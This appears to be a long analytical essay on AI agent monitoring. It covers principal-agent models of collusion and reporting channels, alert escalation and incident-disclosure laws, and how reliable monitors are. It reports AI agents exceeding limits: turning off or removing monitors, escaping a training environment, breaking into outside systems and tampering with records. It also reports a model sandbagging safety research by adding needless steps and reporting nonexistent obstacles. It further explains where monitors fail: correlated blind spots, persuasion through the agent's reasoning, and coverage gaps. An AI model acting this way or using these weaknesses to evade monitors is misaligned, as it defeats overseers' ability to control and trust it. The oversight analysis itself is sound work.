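The 60% is an assumption, and real organisations cannot look it up. *A Theory of Supervision with Endogenous Transaction Costs* instead derives the loss from the size of the stake, the accuracy of the supervision and how strongly the supervisor dislikes risk.

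Later models also change the conclusion in some cases. In a model where the supervisor monitors the agent's effort, Kessler (2000), in *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, found that the possibility of collusion costs the principal nothing extra if the supervisor reports hard information. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, added deals in which the agent pays the supervisor to stop monitoring. In their model, the principal can ignore this danger if supervision is likely to produce information at a low cost.

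### Monitors have no salary, but their keepers do

The reward of at least 6 has no direct equivalent for a software monitor. An AI agent has no wages to share with the monitor, and the monitor has no use for money. The "reward" in model training is a number that developers use to adjust the model. The monitor does not compare that number with an offer from the agent before deciding whether to send an alert.

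Even if nobody bribes a monitor, the scores that developers choose in training can make it report too little. Suppose they count a missed incident as a loss of 9 and a false alarm as a loss of 1. A monitor that minimizes its expected loss will send an alert whenever it puts the chance of an incident above 10%, because 0.1 × 9 equals 0.9 × 1. If the developers tire of false alarms and raise the loss for each one to 9, the threshold rises to 50%, and the monitor will not report an incident that it rates as 40% likely.

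A larger reward for reporting would also not stop an agent from swaying the monitor with text in a transcript, because the agent gives up nothing by writing it. Telemetry is a better safeguard, and it is much like the hard information in Kessler's model, since anyone who receives it can check it.

The OpenAI agents that launched jobs with monitoring turned off did something similar to the deal that Bac and Kucuksenel studied, although no one was paid in that case either.

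Tirole's condition applies much more directly to the people who maintain the monitor. For example, a safety engineer may have to decide whether a series of alerts should delay the release of a new agent. If the product manager would gain 10 from an on-time release, they could offer the engineer a good performance review for not reporting the problem. If such favours keep 60% of their value when passed to the engineer, the engineer needs to gain at least 6 by reporting. A bonus could provide this, but the company would probably do better to take the performance review away from the product manager, who would then have less to offer.

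The rules for auditors and shuttle engineers similarly limit what managers can offer for a favourable report. The finance chief has less to offer a chief auditor when the board decides whether the auditor keeps the job, and the shuttle programme cannot reward engineers with a larger budget when headquarters pays them. Both rules protect appointments or money as well as the reporting channel. A company that gave its monitor a tamper-proof alert channel but let the product team choose the monitor's staff and budget would have copied only part of the precedent.

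### How open channels can backfire

Friebel and Raith (2004), in *Abuse of Authority and Hierarchical Communication*, argue that letting people bypass their superior can harm the organisation. A weak manager may fear that a capable subordinate will go to the top and take the manager's job. The manager can avoid this by hiring someone less capable.

*Strategic Recruiting and the Chain of Command* (Friebel and Raith, 2000), an earlier version of the article, sets out the full model. A top manager hires a middle manager, who hires a subordinate. The middle manager and subordinate work as a team, and the top manager can judge their joint result but not their separate contributions. A good subordinate who works for a bad manager can prove this and get the manager's job, provided that the message reaches the top manager. The probability that it does is called the *openness* of communication, and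 it is zero under a strict chain of command.

Some invented numbers show how openness changes the manager's choice. Suppose that a bad manager's team succeeds 50% of the time with a good subordinate and 20% of the time with a weak one. The manager loses the job if the team fails or if the subordinate's message gets through. Keeping the job is worth 10. Then, leaving aside the cost of recruiting:

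*gain from hiring well = ((1 − openness) × 50% − 20%) × 10*

| Openness | Chance of keeping the job with a good subordinate | Chance with a weak subordinate | Manager's gain from hiring well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 20% | 3 |
| 50% | 25% | 20% | 0.5 |
| 60% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| 100% | 0% | 20% | −2 |

Under a strict chain of command, a bad manager wants a good subordinate because the team succeeds more often. Above 60% openness, a bad manager is safer with a weak subordinate. Good managers do not have this problem in the model because no subordinate can turn out to be better than they are.

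The company therefore has to choose between discovering bad managers and giving managers a reason to hire well. Friebel and Raith prove that complete openness can be best only if at least one of three conditions holds: top management has some control over whom the manager hires, future output matters more than present output, or openness has some other benefit. The last condition is easy to meet when the channel exists to report fraud or danger, so their argument applies much more strongly to open-door policies in general than to a channel for serious misconduct.

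They also considered paying managers who lose their jobs despite good results. This can restore the incentive to hire well, but it may cost too much if the job carries a large pay premium. Another remedy, taking recruitment out of the manager's hands, does not fully solve the problem, because managers can still withhold information from a subordinate they see as a threat, give that person bad evaluations or neglect to train them.

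Friebel and Raith's model is theoretical, and they did not test it on company data. They do cite David Edwards, a Citicorp manager who discovered illegal banking practices and eventually reported them to the board. The board acted against the practices but also fired Edwards for being disruptive. His case supports a simpler point than the one about hiring, which is that a channel can deliver a report and the person who used it can still be fired. Section 806 later addressed this danger for securities fraud.

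### When the bypassed party is an AI agent

A manager has authority over the subordinate who reports past them, but a monitored agent should have no authority over its monitor. The agent also normally does not hire anyone or earn a salary it could lose, so in the formula above the value of keeping the job would be zero, and so would the effect of openness. On this point, the case for a direct channel is stronger for AI agents than for human managers.

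An agent that starts other agents may be an exception. If it could choose the AI model for a sub-agent, and behaved as though being replaced were a loss, it might choose one less likely to expose its mistakes. These economic models of human organisations provide no evidence that AI agents do this, but a company can still guard against it by having its platform choose the permitted AI models. This resembles the control over hiring that makes openness safer in Friebel and Raith's model.

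A direct reporting line bypasses the people who run the agent, and they have jobs to protect. If every serious alert about a coding agent goes straight to a safety committee, the head of the coding team may worry that frequent alerts will look like bad management. If that person chooses the monitor, they have a reason to choose a weak one, much as a bad manager has a reason to prefer weak subordinates. The team could also withhold useful records from the monitor or move difficult work to a place where the monitor does not run.

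This is probably the most important lesson from Friebel and Raith for AI monitoring. The remedy is to have someone outside the team choose the monitor, set its thresholds and decide which records it receives, rather than to send the alerts back through the team. The team can still point out errors and ask for changes, just as managers can dispute an auditor's findings.

A chain of command also keeps senior people from having too much to read. This matters even more with AI agents, because software can send alerts much faster than people can write complaints. If 300 agents each complete ten jobs a night and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of those jobs, it produces 30 false alarms a night. At 20 minutes each, checking them would take ten hours. A committee of directors cannot do this, so the direct channel has to lead first to staff whose job is to review alerts. Those staff must be able to report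 past the agent's team, as chief auditors can take a matter to the board when necessary.

A report that bypasses someone may also leave out what they know. The agent can give its own account in a separate comment, but the engineer in charge may know things that neither the agent nor the monitor does, such as that a server contains only test data. This problem therefore applies to AI agents, but it is fairly easy to reduce, because calling the engineer takes a few minutes and does not give her control over the alert.

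The effect on local responsibility is harder to judge. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* distinguishes the right to make decisions from effective control over them. Giving subordinates more of this control encourages initiative but leaves their superiors with less. If a safety team handles every problem with the coding agents, the engineers who use them may stop looking for problems themselves. This argument depends on how people respond to losing control, so there is no comparable reason to expect an AI agent to lose its sense of responsibility.

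One way to keep the engineers involved is to send them a copy of each alert and expect them to help fix the cause. Under a similar rule from the Institute of Internal Auditors, the chief auditor should normally tell senior management about private meetings with the board, unless, for example, they concern misconduct by a senior manager. Likewise, an engineer who told an agent to borrow a colleague's password should not receive a copy of the alert until the security staff have secured the evidence.

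## Who receives the report and what they can do with it

OpenAI has described the first hour after a serious alert in some detail, but the later steps only in outline. Readers can still follow an alert most of the way from the monitor to the board.

### From the monitor to the person on call

Software sorts the reports before people review them. In March 2026, OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents gave each suspicious session a category and a severity level and alerted a team to investigate, SecurityBrief New Zealand reports. The monitor had by then run for five months and processed tens of millions of sessions. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that none reached the highest severity level and about 1,000 reached the moderate level, which requires human review. Many of the moderate cases came from red-teaming, in which testers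 deliberately provoke misbehaviour.

If "tens of millions" means 20 million, one session in 20,000 needed human attention. That is about seven reports a day, which a small team can read. A board committee that met once a quarter would have about 600 to read at each meeting, which would take 200 hours at 20 minutes each.

The system OpenAI described in October also automatically pages whoever is on duty. When paging is on, a high-priority security alert usually reaches members of the security and training teams within 15 minutes, NDTV Profit reports. Some critical alerts also automatically pause the affected work while people investigate.

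Whether paging is on depends on the workload. Diario TI gives the hours:

| Workload | When an alert can page someone |
|---|---|
| Frontier training | At any hour |
| Internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Never, because paging is off |
| Other monitored work | In working hours |

OpenAI says false alarms make it impractical to keep round-the-clock paging on for everything. That is understandable, but if an agent had used a colleague's password during internal Codex work, the monitor could have correctly flagged the login without paging anyone. Someone might read the finding the next day, which may be soon enough for one misused password but not for an agent that is still moving through another company's servers.

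Leaving alerts for office hours is also a problem. The Hugging Face break-in began in evaluations, which belong in the last row of the table. An alert raised at six on a Friday evening would wait 63 hours, until nine on Monday morning. That is about twice the warning time in OpenAI's replay of the break-in.

Staff cannot meet OpenAI's 30-minute limit for ruling out a critical violation in training and evaluations if an alert raised at midnight does not reach them until morning. OpenAI extended that limit to all tool use by its Astra model after deciding on 7 August that the model might have critical hacking abilities, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

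Automatic pausing would resolve the conflict. Diario TI reports that OpenAI is working on a safeguard that pauses the activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. OpenAI proposed something similar for training in draft guidelines on 29 September. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes an alert system that contacts a person on call and automatically pauses the affected run. But the guidelines don't cover models in internal or external use, and frontier training is the only workload for which OpenAI already wakes people at night.

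Whoever responds to the report can read the evidence, examine the affected systems and contain the damage. In research jobs, a monitor may already have stopped the agent through Control Room. Raj notes that OpenAI's systems for serving outside customers are more centralised and already have ways to take a model down.

Outside customers have a harder job after a stop. OpenAI advises them not to retry the blocked task automatically, to keep the relevant records, and to have the person responsible compare the agent's actions with the intended work. The company offers no general way to resume the conversation, and stopping it does not undo what the agent has already done. The engineer with the broken test system would find that the agent had already logged in and left the repair half finished.

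### From one alert to a decision about the model

The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days after the September escape from its training environment, and resumed on 1 October. Someone well above the person on call presumably made that decision, but neither The Tribune nor NDTV Profit reports who.

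OpenAI has two senior bodies for safety questions: the Safety Advisory Group, which works inside the company, and the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI explains that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before outside customers get it. The company's conclusions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, and the board's committee may oversee them. The word "may" leaves open which cases either body examines.

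Monitoring informs decisions about models as well as individual jobs. During training, OpenAI tracks how often its monitors flag misbehaviour and uses that rate when deciding whether to continue, modify or pause a run. An alert can therefore influence a decision long after the responder has closed it, even if nobody sends the alert itself to the committee.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Software pauses the work after some critical alerts | OpenAI's description |
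| Security and training staff receive high-priority alerts, usually within 15 minutes when paging is on | OpenAI's description |
| Staff pause the activity if they cannot rule out a critical violation within 30 minutes | OpenAI's description, as something it expects of staff |
| On-call staff take a grave alert to senior safety leaders | Inference |
| The Safety Advisory Group and the board's committee look at whether a model may advance | OpenAI's description, with the word "may" |
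| Either body hears about a single grave alert before the next review | Inference |

The inferences are reasonable, since it would be strange for a company to keep a serious break-in from its safety committee until the next scheduled review. But a reporting line that depends on good sense is weaker than one backed by a written rule, especially when the news is unwelcome.

It is also hard to find out who can withdraw a model already in use. Carlucci and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and the AI risk organisation SaferAI, examined public documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Help Net Security reports that several powers in the published safety frameworks have no named owner, including the power to pause, restrict or reroute a model. One named role can approve temporary use of a model before an audit has finished, but the public record names no role that can reverse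 that approval.

Someone inside each company may well hold these powers without any public announcement. An employee responding to an incident needs only that person's phone number. Outsiders need to know more, because they cannot tell whether the person who can withdraw a model is also responsible for its sales. OpenAI announced in 2024 that its Safety and Security Committee could delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns. This gives the committee a clear power over new models, but delaying a release does not stop an agent that is already running.

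Who counts as "the top" therefore depends on what needs to happen. Software acts fastest, and staff on call can judge an unusual case within minutes. Only senior leaders or the board can decide whether the company should keep using a model, and they are the highest safety tier in the strict sense. An outside auditor usually cannot stop anything but can contradict the company in public. A government can punish the company, though it may not hear about the incident for days or weeks. A company needs more than one of these recipients, because a committee is of little use when an incident happens at midnight, and the night staff cannot tell the chief executive to abandon a product.

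### Who may sort the alerts

The people at the top of the reporting line cannot read every alert, so someone below them has to decide which ones to pass on. The line stays independent only if whoever sorts the alerts is neither the monitored agent nor the team that benefits from its work. An agent that sorts alerts about itself is again reporting on itself, and a product team with a release date has a reason to rate a serious alert as moderate.

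OpenAI's arrangement seems to meet this condition only in part. High-priority alerts go to the security team, which does not depend on any one training run, but also to the training team, which wants the run to continue. The training team should still receive them, because its members are most likely to know that an apparent break-in is part of an exercise. They should supply such facts and be able to pause their own work at any time, but only the security team should be able to dismiss the alert. If the two teams disagree, the work should stay paused until someone senior to both decides.

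Independence does not guarantee that reports are sorted well, either. Security staff gain nothing from a product launch, but they do benefit from having fewer alerts to handle. Help Net Security describes companies trimming monitoring rules that have never flagged anything real and accumulating exceptions to access rules. Each change may be sensible on its own, but all of them reduce the safety margin.

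A committee can check how staff sort alerts without reading every one. Suppose staff close 600 alerts in a quarter, 12 of which were real incidents. An independent reviewer who rereads 50 of the 600, chosen at random, has about a 65% chance of seeing at least one of the 12. With 150, the chance is about 97%. Rereading 150 alerts at 20 minutes each takes 50 hours, which is too much for directors but manageable for an auditor who reports to them. The reviewer still has to recognise a wrongly closed alert, so the sample should include the original records as well as the staff's summaries.

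### Auditors from outside

OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to let *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work inside the company, examine their safety practices. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic says its evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's and will be able to watch training and speak with staff. People with that access could reread closed alerts and find out who really has the power to withdraw a model.

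Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Accenture, a consulting firm. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. The two also have other business together, including a shared group that is part of a partnership they made public in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. The same condition applies to sorting alerts, and Accenture does not appear to meet it. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for access, reporting and funding, and it is discussing trials with non-profits that would use their own money.

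A company can influence an auditor without paying it. METR assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. There are good reasons for this, such as protecting trade secrets, but readers of the summary cannot know what an earlier draft contained. Carlucci and colleagues suggest publishing aggregated or redacted figures and giving the complete operational data to a designated auditor, such as a national AI safety institute. That would at least let one outside body compare the public version with the full record.

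In September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other large developers signed an accord at the White House that committed their companies to independent external auditors. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignores it risks embarrassment rather than a fine. Tom's Guide points out that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can examine and what the public learns. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection and competition agency, has separately opened an investigation into the industry.

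### Telling the public and the authorities

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced what the company calls a voluntary procedure for publishing cases of misbehaviour by its models. Any employee can flag a possible incident. Senior safety and alignment leaders receive these flags and decide whether to investigate, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

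Investigators then put each case on one of three tracks. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. It has set no deadline for complex cases, such as those in which it may have to notify another organisation. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face break-in would have been a complex case, so OpenAI would have had no target date for telling the public about the most serious known incident.

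OpenAI could promise a short first notice by a fixed date and leave the details for later, since a full account published too soon may be wrong or may reveal a security hole that the victim has not yet closed.

The larger weakness is that OpenAI decides what to publish. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* cites a Reuters report that the company's agents took over a dormant German wiki site in the spring, and that OpenAI officials knew and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI later said that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The company also acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders had made them public, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a library of software packages.

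The framework should help with cases like the wiki, because it covers misbehaviour that falls short of a security breach. OpenAI published six cases with it. In the oldest, from October 2025, a model could not find the information it needed, so it uploaded a file to the internet and then tried to cite it in its answer. The public learned of this 11 months later. OpenAI describes the six cases as an incomplete first set and warns that they do not show how common such behaviour is.

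California's SB 53, an advanced AI law signed in September 2025, removes some of this discretion. Developers of the largest models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These assessments and summaries are among the duties for which Carlucci and colleagues found no publicly named owner.

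The law defines an incident narrowly, and most of the definition concerns death, injury or a catastrophe that has already begun. The part closest to a monitor's work covers a model that uses deception to evade its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The borrowed password would not qualify. The agent that switched off OpenAI's security alerts probably wouldn't either, since by the company's account it had misread an instruction and deceived nobody. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the Hugging Face agents' tampering with their own records showed a high enough risk to qualify.

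The European Union's AI Act places a broader duty on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, who must document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 suggests submitting the first report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

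| Commitment or duty | Who must hear | How soon | What happens if a company ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's misalignment framework | The public, if OpenAI decides to publish | Six or 12 business days; no fixed time for complex cases | No legal penalty under the framework |
| SB 53, critical incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services, or another authority in an emergency | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer |
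| SB 53, risk from internal use | The same office | Normally every three months | The same penalty |
| EU AI Act | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | The Commission can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House accord | Independent external auditors | No deadline that Tom's Guide reports | No legal penalty, because the accord is voluntary |

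None of these would help anyone stop an agent in time. A report that arrives after 15 days is useful for finding a pattern across several companies or for checking whether one of them has fixed a fault. OpenAI is still working on proposals for reporting safety, security and misalignment incidents to the federal government, according to The Indian Express.

SB 53 also requires large developers to give employees who work on these risks an anonymous way to report a serious danger within the company. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and must share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out anyone a report accuses. An engineer who believes that colleagues wrongly closed an alert can therefore bring it to the company's leadership, if the danger is serious enough.

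The 15 days begin only when the developer discovers the incident. This gives developers an incentive to monitor their agents less, because thorough monitoring will uncover more incidents to report, and a company that hardly monitors them can truthfully report none. The quarterly summaries reduce this problem somewhat, because they are due whether or not a monitor has found anything.

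## How far the monitor itself can be relied on

A monitor that has reported nothing for three months may be watching well-behaved agents, or it may be missing incidents. How much a second monitor would help depends on whether it misses the same incidents as the first. Software engineers learned forty years ago not to assume that separate systems fail in different cases.

### Programs that fail together

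Engineers who build safety-critical software sometimes have several teams write the same program separately, then run all the versions at once and use the majority's output. The method works best if the versions fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether they do in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two universities, working separately from the same specification, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test cases.

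Six versions never failed, and each of the others gave the right answer in more than 99% of cases. But in 1,255 cases at least two versions failed together, far more than would be expected if they had failed independently. Some students had made the same mistake, while others had made different mistakes that caused failures in the same awkward cases.

Language models probably have more in common than those students did, because developers train them on overlapping text and sometimes build one model from another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. In one collection of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong answers would have matched 33% of the time. In a second collection, where most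 questions had ten options, the models matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random choices. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

The owner of a monitor needs to know how often two monitors would both miss the same incident. These percentages don't quite measure this, because they describe how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. A monitor usually gives a yes-or-no verdict, so two monitors that both miss an incident have necessarily given the same wrong answer.

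Kim and colleagues simulated hiring by twenty firms. Each firm picked a language model at random to rank the same applicants for the same job, then interviewed the top quarter. If the firms had ranked applicants independently, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview anywhere. With language models, the figure was around 20%, so the rankings were far from independent. Some of this overlap is reasonable, since a poor applicant should do badly everywhere, so the figure doesn't measure shared mistakes alone.

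### What a second monitor adds

Suppose that two monitors each miss 10% of incidents, and that staff investigate whenever either one raises an alarm. An incident then gets through only if both miss it. The chance of this is:

*both miss = a × b + r × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))*

Here *a* and *b* are the two miss rates and *r* is the correlation between the misses. If *r* is 0, a miss by one monitor has no bearing on whether the other misses too, and the two together miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If *r* is 0.5, they miss:

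*0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055*

That is 5.5%, so 55 of every 1,000 incidents get past both monitors instead of 10. When the first monitor misses an incident, the second has a 55% chance of missing it too, although it misses only 10% of incidents overall.

The second monitor also adds false alarms. If each monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs, the two together flag almost 2% when their mistakes are independent and about 1.5% when the correlation is 0.5. In the correlated case, adding the second monitor increases false alarms by about half and removes a little under half of the misses. That may well be worthwhile, but independent monitors would reduce misses tenfold.

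A company choosing a second monitor may therefore do better with a weaker model that makes different mistakes from the first monitor than with a stronger one from the same family as the first. In the following invented example, the first monitor again misses 10%.

| Second monitor | Its own miss rate | Correlation with the first | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger, same family | 8% | 0.6 | 5.7% |
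| Weaker, very different | 20% | 0.1 | 3.2% |
| Weaker, only somewhat different | 20% | 0.4 | 6.8% |

The weaker monitor is much worse than the stronger relative when used alone, but clearly better as a second monitor if its correlation with the first is below about 0.31.

A model from another developer may not be different enough. In the first collection of questions, Kim and colleagues found that, after adjusting for accuracy, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about two percentage points more often than other pairs. Accuracy mattered more, with better models making more similar mistakes even when they came from different companies. In the second collection, sharing a company increased agreement on wrong answers by about seven points, and sharing a basic design by about eight. So a company that uses a rival's best model as its second monitor may be getting less variety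 than it thinks. It should measure how often the two monitors make the same mistakes on cases where it already knows the answer.

### Judging a relative's work

Related models can also judge each other leniently, even without anything like favouritism. Kim and colleagues used the answers of each company's most accurate model to mark the other models. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it counted shared wrong answers as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

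A monitor has a different job from an examiner but could make the same errors. If it is weaker than the agent, as Anthropic's monitors are, it may question good work that it does not understand and approve mistakes that it would have made itself. Help Net Security reports that when an OpenAI agent removed a monitor in October 2026, its sub-agent had read the same loosely worded instruction as permission to do so.

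The AI Security Institute has tested one OpenAI model as a monitor of another. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra read records from a security simulation in which GPT-6 Astra had committed violations. GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of the violations when it had the record of the agent's actions, and 51% when it also had the agent's full chain of thought.

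The institute warned that models from one family may have similar blind spots. Its test can't show how much of the problem came from the family relationship, because it didn't include an equally capable monitor from another developer. OpenAI had temporarily asked the institute to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, and the institute said this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. OpenAI's published account of the model also leaves out how many records the comparison involved and why the monitor did worse with more to read.

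### When the agent's reasoning persuades the monitor

Something similar happened with four real incidents at Anthropic, in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the evaluators had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, it later withdrew that description and blamed biased reasoning and recklessness.

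In an incident involving the model Mythos 5, a monitor flagged about 1% of the agent's actions when it could read the chain of thought and about 50% when it could not. Diario TI (2026) reports these figures among METR's findings, while noze traces them to Anthropic's September assessment. The most likely explanation is that the reasoning contained a justification for each action and the monitor accepted it, much as a human reviewer can become anchored on an agent's account of its code.

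The percentages are per action, not per incident, so the 1% looks slightly worse than it is. If staff investigate after a single flag, a run with 100 harmful actions has a 63% chance of producing at least one flag at 1% per action. But this assumes that the monitor judges each action independently. If the same mistaken belief, such as "this is only a simulation", seems to justify all 100 actions, a monitor that misses one because of it will probably miss the rest.

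Monitors can still benefit from reading an agent's reasoning. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI researchers found that a weak monitor watching a strong agent did better with more computing time, and that the extra time helped more when the monitor could read the chain of thought. The monitor also did better when the researchers asked the agent follow-up questions and gave the monitor the reasoning behind the answers. Exame also mentions conference papers in which the written reasoning exposed problems that the actions alone did not.

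Nobody seems to have a reliable rule for when the agent's reasoning will help the monitor and when it will mislead it. A cautious company could run the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and investigate if either run raises an alarm. In the Mythos 5 incident, the run without the reasoning would have flagged half the actions. Running the monitor twice uses more computing and produces more false alarms, so it suits work where a missed incident would be serious. It may also be a cheaper way to get varied judgments than adding a second developer's model, because the two runs start from different evidence.

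### How much of the activity a monitor examines

A monitor's reliability depends on more than how well it judges what it reads. According to Diario TI, Google DeepMind proposed in June 2026 judging monitoring by its coverage, its ability to detect problems and its response time. Response time corresponds roughly to *delay*, the time between a harmful action and the moment someone who can stop the agent learns of it.

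If problems are equally common in examined and unexamined activity, the share of all problems that the monitor flags is its coverage multiplied by its detection rate. With 90% coverage and 80% detection, that is 72%. If 40% of problems instead occurred in the unexamined 10% of activity, the monitor would flag only 48% of them.

The worry that problems will occur in activity the monitor doesn't examine is realistic. The Hugging Face break-in began in unmonitored evaluations, and Diario TI reports that Claude's unauthorised intrusions took place in activity that Anthropic sampled at 0.2%. Sampling at that rate provides almost no monitoring for a single break-in. A problem confined to one transcript has a 1 in 500 chance of reaching the monitor, and it would have to occur in about 350 transcripts for the monitor to have an even chance of examining at least one.

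Both companies have since extended their monitoring. According to OpenAI's November 2026 account, its monitoring covers frontier models in most internal and external settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools. For outside developers, Diario TI reports that it covers requests with tools through the Responses API, one of OpenAI's two main programming interfaces, but not through the other, Chat Completions. The monitor may also have less context when OpenAI has promised a customer not to keep any data. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes extending monitoring to "most other forms" of internal work by its frontier agents, but Anthropic has not published an overall percentage.

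Companies' own coverage figures also need checking. METR found gaps in Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026. That same month, OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of its internal coding traffic was outside its monitoring. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, tested OpenAI's monitoring from inside the company that summer, they found coverage gaps. Because of these gaps, about 10% of the Codex traffic that was due to be monitored between May and July may have gone unreviewed. Both figures could be correct, because a company can connect a session to its monitor without the monitor reading all of it. Readers of a coverage figure therefore need to know whether it counts the sessions connected to the monitor or the activity the monitor actually read.

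Anthropic found by accident that a search can easily leave out important records. To look for break-ins, it first used an AI agent to quickly find transcripts from evaluations in which it believed Claude might have had internet access. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but the agent had missed a set that also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while collecting records for METR. It contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

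Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and then had Claude check the 9.2 million matches for anything serious. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

This is much better evidence than the first scan, but a search that detected only half of all incidents would still have a 1 in 16 chance of finding all four known ones. Anthropic also knew what those four looked like when it designed the search, and Claude was judging the work of other Claude models. The search was for unauthorised internet activity, so it would not have found, say, an agent that quietly did poor work.

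### Why nobody knows the detection rate

A monitor's detection rate is hard to measure on live traffic because nobody knows how many problems the traffic contains. Staff can read the runs that the monitor did not flag, but if 1 in 10,000 of those contains a problem, they would have to read about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding even one. At 20 minutes each, that would take about 10,000 hours.

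Testers check a monitor's reliability by building cases where they can tell whether the agent misbehaved. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies monitors, describes giving an agent an ordinary main task and a side task that stands for the misbehaviour. The tester can then check whether the agent carried out the side task and whether the monitor flagged it.

OpenAI tests its monitors with recorded incidents, simulated attacks and artificial transcripts, according to Diario TI, but has published no detection rates. It acknowledges that Sol outperformed the related models Terra and Luna as a monitor partly because its staff had optimised the monitor's instructions for Sol.

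In OpenAI's best-known test, a replay of the Hugging Face incident, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the first escape and more than 30 hours before the breach. This is encouraging, because 30 hours is ample time to stop an agent. But OpenAI expanded its monitoring after studying the incident, so its staff knew what the monitors had to catch, which made the test easier. The replay also assumed that the monitors were running, when the original problem was that they were not. And because recorded agents cannot react, the test left out whatever the agents might have done after someone began to intervene. No outside organisation has published a check of the result.

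A better test would use several incidents that the monitor's developers had never seen, mixed with many harmless runs. The developers would have to report false alarms as well as detections, because a monitor that flagged everything would also have passed the replay.

The September escape from OpenAI's training environment is better evidence in one way, because the monitor flagged it live and nobody had prepared the monitor for that case. But this is only one success, and a company learns about its monitor's successes far more easily than about its failures. The escape also happened during frontier training, the only kind of work where an alert could page someone at any hour.

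OpenAI's monitors have failed in at least one case. Zvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI's report that its researchers had noticed Astra adding needless preliminary steps, abandoning working solutions and reporting nonexistent obstacles during safety research. The monitors did not flag this as misalignment, and in most sessions the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform. In a coding test, Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria when the testers presented the task as safety research, and about 16% when they presented a matching task as capabilities work.

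It is unclear whether Astra did this deliberately. Marcus Williams, whom Zvi also quotes, suggests that the model may have found the tasks suspicious but not wanted to refuse them openly. Either way, people noticed a pattern of poor work that the monitors had missed. Unlike a login under a colleague's name, work that is 40% worse than it could be leaves no definite event in a log. An overall detection rate could easily hide a difference in how well monitors catch the two.

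### Fewer alerts and newer models

The number of alerts alone does not show how often an agent misbehaves, because it also depends on how many problems the monitor detects. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that Astra produced about half as many higher-severity flags as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra could have behaved better, or the monitor could have missed more of its problems. For example, a monitor that detects 80% of 100 problems raises 80 correct flags. If it raises only 40, there could be 50 problems at the same detection rate, or 100 problems at a detection rate of 40%.

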